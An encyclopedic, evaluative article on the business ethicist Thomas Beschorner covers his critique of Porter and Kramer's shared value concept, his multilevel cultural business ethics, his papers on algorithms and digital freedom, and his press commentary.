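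The other two awards went to a method that helps people plan their lives and careers, and to a study of how employees of the toolmaker Hilti coped with the pandemic. Both teams had done empirical research, whereas Beschorner and Kolmar won for public argument. In *Three research projects receive the "HSG Impact Award 2022" (2022)*, the university supports its choice by reporting that one article on ZEIT Online, which defended treating unvaccinated people differently, was read well over 500,000 times. It also credits the series with shaping the political debate, but names no decision that the articles influenced. The figure is good evidence that the article reached a large public, but not that it persuaded anyone. Some readers may have opened and shared it because the headline angered them.

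## Research and public writing since 2011

The University of St. Gallen lists almost 300 publications under Beschorner's name, including newspaper articles. Much of his writing since 2011 concerns whether companies can act for moral reasons or only for profit. He took a firm position on this question in 2013, in a dispute over a management idea from Harvard.

### The dispute over shared value

The idea came from the strategy scholar Michael Porter and the consultant Mark Kramer. In *Creating Shared Value* (2011), they blame the public's loss of trust in business partly on companies that chase short-term results and overlook the needs of customers, suppliers and neighbours. They define shared value as business practices that make a company more competitive and also improve conditions in the communities where it works. They reject the usual assumption that a social benefit must cost the company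 money, arguing that accidents and wasted energy already cost it money and that unmet needs such as better nutrition are markets.

One of Porter and Kramer's examples is cocoa farming in Côte d'Ivoire. Fair trade buyers pay farmers more for the same crop, which can raise incomes by 10 to 20 percent. Early studies suggest that investment in growing methods and local suppliers can raise them by more than 300 percent, and the companies that buy the cocoa gain too. Porter and Kramer want to increase the total value created in this way, and they regard fair trade as mostly redistribution.

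Most academics who cited the article approved of it. In *Contesting the Value of "Creating Shared Value"* (2014), Crane, Palazzo, Spence and colleagues checked 250 of the citations and rated 89 percent broadly positive and 2 percent negative.

Beschorner was among the early critics of Porter and Kramer's concept of creating shared value. He called his 2013 comment *The One-Trick Pony Approach*, after a Paul Simon song about a horse that can do only one trick. In a passage that csr-news quoted, he objects that Porter and Kramer can see companies only as calculators of benefits, which is "both normatively inadequate and empirically wrong". He and Thomas Hajduk, a colleague at the institute, published the criticism in a newspaper in June 2014 under the title *Der Wolf im Schafspelz* ("the wolf in sheep's clothing"). Beschorner and Hajduk (2015) set it out in full in *Creating Shared Value*.

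They do see some merit in the idea. Porter and Kramer ask what companies can contribute, whereas older advice only told companies how to avoid damage to their reputation. They also start from needs rather than products. A carmaker that thinks about people's need for mobility may offer car sharing as well as cars.

Beschorner and Hajduk first object that Porter and Kramer attack a straw man by describing CSR as charity peripheral to the business. They say hardly anyone in research or practice still understands it this way. They write that CSR concerns how a company earns its profits, not how it spends them, and they think a bachelor's student would lose marks for describing it as Porter and Kramer do. The objection is convincing about research but weaker about practice, because Porter and Kramer were describing what most companies do, and Beschorner and Hajduk offer no figures to show otherwise.

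Their more important objection concerns cases where the interests of the company and society differ. If accidents at the sawmill delay deliveries, the furniture company gains from helping to pay for safer saws, and a manager who has read Porter and Kramer may notice this. But if the mill replaces injured workers quickly and delivers on time, the furniture company gains nothing from safer saws, and the idea of shared value gives the manager no reason to act. For such cases, Porter and Kramer refer to the law and ethical standards without explaining which standards they mean.

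In 2014 Porter and Kramer replied to Crane and colleagues, who had made several of the same objections as Beschorner, and their reply also bears on his. They wrote that obeying the law and behaving responsibly are prerequisites for creating shared value. They dismissed as wishful thinking the hope that companies will give up their core purpose for the greater good. They said their own idea had changed companies because it matched social progress with self-interest. Crane and colleagues answered that all the hard problems lie in the prerequisites, and that nobody could prove Porter and Kramer's article had changed companies' behaviour.

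The critics are right about the sawmill. The moral question is settled once the company has met its ethical obligations, and shared value plays no part in that. Porter and Kramer still have a practical point, since appeals to profit may persuade managers who would ignore an appeal to duty. Beschorner and Hajduk do not show how often companies accept a loss for moral reasons.

Beschorner and Hajduk propose that companies see themselves as members of society with an economic task. In their view, profit remains legitimate but needs a moral basis. Companies also need rules, such as a code of conduct, so that employees do not have to solve every moral problem alone and managers cannot act arbitrarily. Finally, companies need whistleblowing channels and employees who can discuss a claim with the people making it, including people with no power over the company.

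Beschorner and Hajduk also criticise their own profession. Thomas Dyllick, another management scholar, had observed that academics discuss the limits of such concepts with one another but emphasise competitive advantage when they teach managers. Beschorner and Hajduk ask why managers should not hear where the debate stands, and they compare the simplified version to snake oil. However, their own institute made much the same appeal to competitive advantage with its compamedia seal.

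### Ulrich's critic and his colleagues

In December 2013, Beschorner submitted his programme for a cultural business ethics to the zfwu. He argues that Homann and Ulrich both mistakenly think modern societies have split into separate systems and that only calculation counts in the economic one, though Homann welcomes this and Ulrich regrets it. Beschorner cites the American sociologist Jeffrey Alexander against them, who held that economic life is "never simply instrumental" because culture always shapes it. He also extends Alexander's criticism that Habermas had lost his sociology, arguing that Ulrich's ethics lacked a sociology from the start.

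Beschorner also complains that Ulrich's school criticises economic theory but not economic practice. That seems overstated, since Ulrich asks whose claims a manager has set aside, which is a question about practice. The complaint is fairer if he means that Ulrich does not study how managers come to set those claims aside.

Beschorner returned to Ulrich's work in 2018, in a chapter written with Lorch for *The Routledge Companion to Business Ethics*. *Integrative Economic Ethics: Concept and Critique*, as its title indicates, both presents Ulrich's approach and criticises it. The chapter gave English-speaking readers an account of the theory by Ulrich's successor.

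Two years later Springer published *Wirtschafts- und Unternehmensethik*, a volume covering the whole field, which Beschorner edited with four colleagues from the zfwu: Brink, Hollstein, Hübscher and Schumann. Hübscher also took part in the next debate over his theory as a co-author, and Brink as a critic.

### Cultural business ethics

Beschorner's fullest account of the theory in English is an article for *ORDO*, the yearbook of the ordoliberal tradition, whose followers want the state to set a firm framework for competition. Beschorner is the only author of the article, which is catalogued as *Cultural Business Ethics: A Multilevel Theory* (2024), with Jan Schnellenbach and Detlef Aufderheide as editors. It came out online in 2025 with "Approach" instead of "Theory" in its title.

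In *Cultural Business Ethics: A Multilevel Approach* (2025), Beschorner begins by distinguishing two meanings of culture. Management researchers often treat it as a climate, one variable among others that may raise or lower a firm's performance. Beschorner follows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom culture is the web of meanings in which people live. In this sense, buying, selling and calculating are themselves cultural practices, so a business's culture is not separate from its economic activity.

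He then describes five levels at which researchers can study business. In 2013 he had compared the same levels with the assumptions of neoclassical economics, the standard theory of markets.

| Level | Neoclassical economics | Cultural business ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Action | People maximise their own benefit | People follow habit, calculation or conviction |
| Social relations | People exchange things | Exchange is one kind of relationship among many |
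| Institutions | Incentives steer behaviour | Customs, incentives and norms that people consider legitimate all steer it |
| Organisations | Firms are rational units that managers control | Several ways of reasoning operate in a firm and often conflict |
| Society | The economy is an autonomous system | The economy, politics, law, religion and other spheres affect one another |

The right-hand column includes the economist's assumptions as special cases, so Beschorner presents his approach as an extension of economics. He is less careful in the abstract of a book chapter on CSR that the University of St. Gallen lists under his name. It proposes moving on from homo oeconomicus to a "homo culturalis", which sounds like a replacement, something the 2025 article expressly does not offer.

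Beschorner introduces two terms to describe organisations. A firm is multi-rational if people inside it can reason in more than one way, for instance about fairness as well as cost. It is poly-lingual if it can deal with courts, campaigners and governments in their own terms. He considers being multi-rational a condition of being poly-lingual. A company may also learn to talk to campaigners without changing internally, which sociologists call decoupling and critics call greenwashing.

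The level of society matters because managers often say that the market forces them to maximise profit. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann seems to support them. In his theory, each social system has its own code, and the economy's code is paying or not paying. Beschorner points out that even Luhmann allowed organisations to respond to several systems at once. A firm, for example, has to obey the law and meet technical standards as well as earn money. Beschorner prefers Weber's looser idea of "spheres of value", which have their own logic but remain open enough to clash.

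Such clashes can produce what he calls hybrid institutions, rules that bring the concerns of civil society into business. He illustrates the connections between the levels with CSR standards in general, but the timber buyer offers a more concrete example. Campaigners and companies argue about dangerous workplaces, and one result is SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The furniture company decides to buy only from certified sawmills, which adds a normative rule alongside its price targets. Someone adds a safety line to the purchasing form. The buyer and her colleagues begin to talk about accidents, and after a year she checks the certificate as routinely as she checks the wood's moisture.

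Influence also runs upwards. The colleague who refused to countersign the order may persuade the head of purchasing to change the form before any standard exists. The company may then write a standard for the whole industry with competitors, unions and campaigners. Or it may add the line to the form but still pay bonuses only for low prices, so the buyer ticks the box without reading the certificate. A researcher who looked only at the company's published code would miss this decoupling.

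Beschorner studies the industry as an organisational field, meaning all the organisations that deal with one another over an issue. Researchers using stakeholder theory usually put the firm at the centre and study its relations with each group. Researchers using the field concept start from the issue, here the accidents, and also study how the union deals with the certifier or the certifier with the government. In this approach, firms help make the rules by lobbying and negotiating over them, whereas in Homann's scheme the state sets the rules and firms act within them.

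The concept also helps assign responsibility for harm that no single organisation caused. Beschorner draws on the American philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people share responsibility for an injustice when they take part in the processes that produce it. Each participant's share depends on their power, privilege, interests and ability to act together with others. A large furniture chain would therefore owe the sawmill's workers more than a small joiner would, though neither caused the accidents. Beschorner insists that only actors can be responsible and that blaming "the system" leaves nobody to hold to account. He concedes that Young's criteria still need a better ethical foundation.

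### What changed since the dissertation

Weber's types of action, the role of routines and the refusal to derive conviction from self-interest come from the dissertation. Most of the structure is newer. In 2002 Beschorner worked mainly with individuals and the customs of a firm. The fields, hybrid institutions and spheres of society came later and allow the theory to cover companies as political actors.

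He has also become more cautious about rejecting Habermas's claim that economic thinking is taking over the rest of life. In 2013 he used Alexander's work to argue against it. In 2025 he still sided with Alexander but allowed that Habermas might be right, and he treated the takeover as an extreme case with which researchers can compare real societies. This change is an improvement, because only evidence can show how far economic thinking has spread. It also brings his position closer to Ulrich's.

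The other change concerns ethics. The 2025 article belongs to social science, and Beschorner refers readers to a separate normative strand, which he developed with Hübscher and Kettner, two of his earlier commentators. In *Kulturalistische (Wirtschafts)Ethik* (2021), the three distinguish a cultural theory of normativity from a normative theory of culture and aim to combine social science with ethics consistently.

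As Beschorner summarises it, this ethics starts from the way people give one another reasons in everyday life. He no longer assumes that moral standards exist before such exchanges. He names three minimal conditions for a good exchange: it must be rational and coherent, include the people concerned, and allow them to learn morally. Critics can use these conditions to judge a practice from within.

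Beschorner can use these conditions to distinguish the man at the furniture company who would not sign for the timber from the manager loyal to his clan. The manager excludes the applicant he rejects from the discussion of the reasons for the decision, while the man at the furniture company brings in workers whom the form had left out.

This raises a new question about where the conditions come from. If they hold for every culture, they resemble the general principles of discourse ethics, and Beschorner has not moved as far from Ulrich as he suggests. If they come from particular practices, the clan can answer that inclusion is not part of its practices.

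In *I like – I wish – What if*, published in the zfwu, Brink calls the 2021 proposal a bold new design but questions whether the field needs another debate about foundations. He grew up academically with the quarrel between Homann's and Ulrich's schools, and he fears that business ethics could lose the recognition it has won among practitioners if a new quarrel breaks out. He adds that scholars in other countries have largely given up such debates.

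Brink's worry is partly justified, because the theory is still mostly a framework. Beschorner admits that good theories already exist for each level and claims novelty only for connecting them. A researcher can use the framework to describe the furniture company's success and its decoupling equally well, but cannot yet predict which will happen. Beschorner leaves that to comparative studies, for example of why corporate misconduct is common in some industries and rare in others. Until there are enough of these studies, the framework will help researchers more with finding questions than with answering them.

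### Digital technology

Beschorner's writing on digital technology is a small part of his work and appeared mostly in 2021 and 2022. The University of St. Gallen summarises three of the papers. In *Triage 4.0* (2021), he and Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems, examine the use of large health datasets and artificial intelligence in medicine. They expect better diagnoses and lower costs, but also discrimination and a hidden selection of patients by genes or behaviour. Many such effects show up only after years. They conclude that handing decisions about patients to machines could be dangerous and would conflict with human rights.

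*Algorithms, Decision-making, and the Human Outside the Code* (2021) questions whether algorithms decide anything. It argues that deciding means imagining a future that the data do not contain and justifying one's choice. On this view, an algorithm that scores a loan applicant only calculates, and a person at the bank decides. The title plays on the common demand for a "human in the loop" who checks the machine's output, a role Beschorner thinks is too small. AI systems have since learned to write out reasons for their results, so his argument now also depends on the claim that producing reasons is different from being answerable for them.

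*Digital Freedom: Opening Up the Debate* (2022) is about what freedom means online. Most writers on the subject understand freedom as the absence of interference, so they worry about surveillance and censorship. The philosophers Axel Honneth and John Christman take a broader view. Honneth argues that people become free through relationships in which they recognise one another, while Christman defends a positive idea of freedom, which concerns what people are able to do and be. For example, a social network user is free in the narrow sense if nobody stops her from posting, but she is hardly free in the broader sense because she has no say in the rules that determine who sees her posts.

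This leads to demands for new forms of political participation, more diversity and awareness in the digital industry, and regulation that brings out the social potential of technology. A liberal can object that governments have often restricted people in the name of a higher freedom, and that a regulator who decides which uses of technology are valuable may do so again. Political participation partly meets this objection by giving users a voice in the rules, but it does not protect a minority that wants to be left alone.

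### Writing for the press

Beschorner writes widely for newspapers. The University of St. Gallen lists articles he published between 2022 and 2024 in ZEIT Online, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) and *Handelsblatt*, on subjects from the football World Cup to the estrangement between science and society. He often writes with colleagues, including Guido Palazzo, a critic of shared value, with whom he wrote a 2022 piece on Twitter's management.

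Many of the headlines on Beschorner's articles are provocative. In 2022 he defended climate activism under the title "Without troublemakers, no progress", and a year later he and Markus Scholz wrote in *Handelsblatt* that corporate sustainability plans are often deceptive packaging. He called a 2022 article on windfall taxes "The rotten fruits of the crisis", and wrote in another that Elon Musk was turning Twitter from a *Gasthaus* into a *Wirtshaus*, two German words for an inn. The title of his 2023 article on the European Union's AI Act parodies the warning in German drug advertisements by telling readers to ask their AI company about risks and side effects.

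These subjects raise difficult problems. A windfall tax applies to profits that come from a crisis rather than a company's own effort, but governments find it difficult to tell the two apart, and investors may hold back if they expect new taxes after every good year. Disruptive protest can put climate change on the agenda but also turn people against the policies it is meant to advance. At Twitter, the owner's right to run his company conflicts with the public's interest in a forum that many people use for politics.

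After the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, Beschorner wrote one article on the difficulties of morality with Martin Kolmar and another on corporate responsibility and politics with Hajduk. Short versions of both appeared in the NZZ, and the economist Rainer Maurer published a critical response.

In 2024 he turned to companies and democracy. He warned in ZEIT Online of a "highly dangerous liaison" between business and the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party, and wrote with Scholz in the FAZ about companies as political actors. He also produced a booklet with Taubken on what companies can do for democracy.

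Beschorner's work with Hajduk provides the academic basis for this. It holds that companies already take part in politics when they lobby or donate to campaigns, so they cannot claim to be neutral, and they share responsibility for the rules they influence. A critic can answer that voters have given companies no mandate, and that more political activity would increase the power of business, which is already too great. A critic can also point out that if a company may campaign against the AfD because it is a political actor, another may support the party for the same reason. Beschorner can reject the second case only with a moral standard, such as his condition that a discussion must include everyone concerned.
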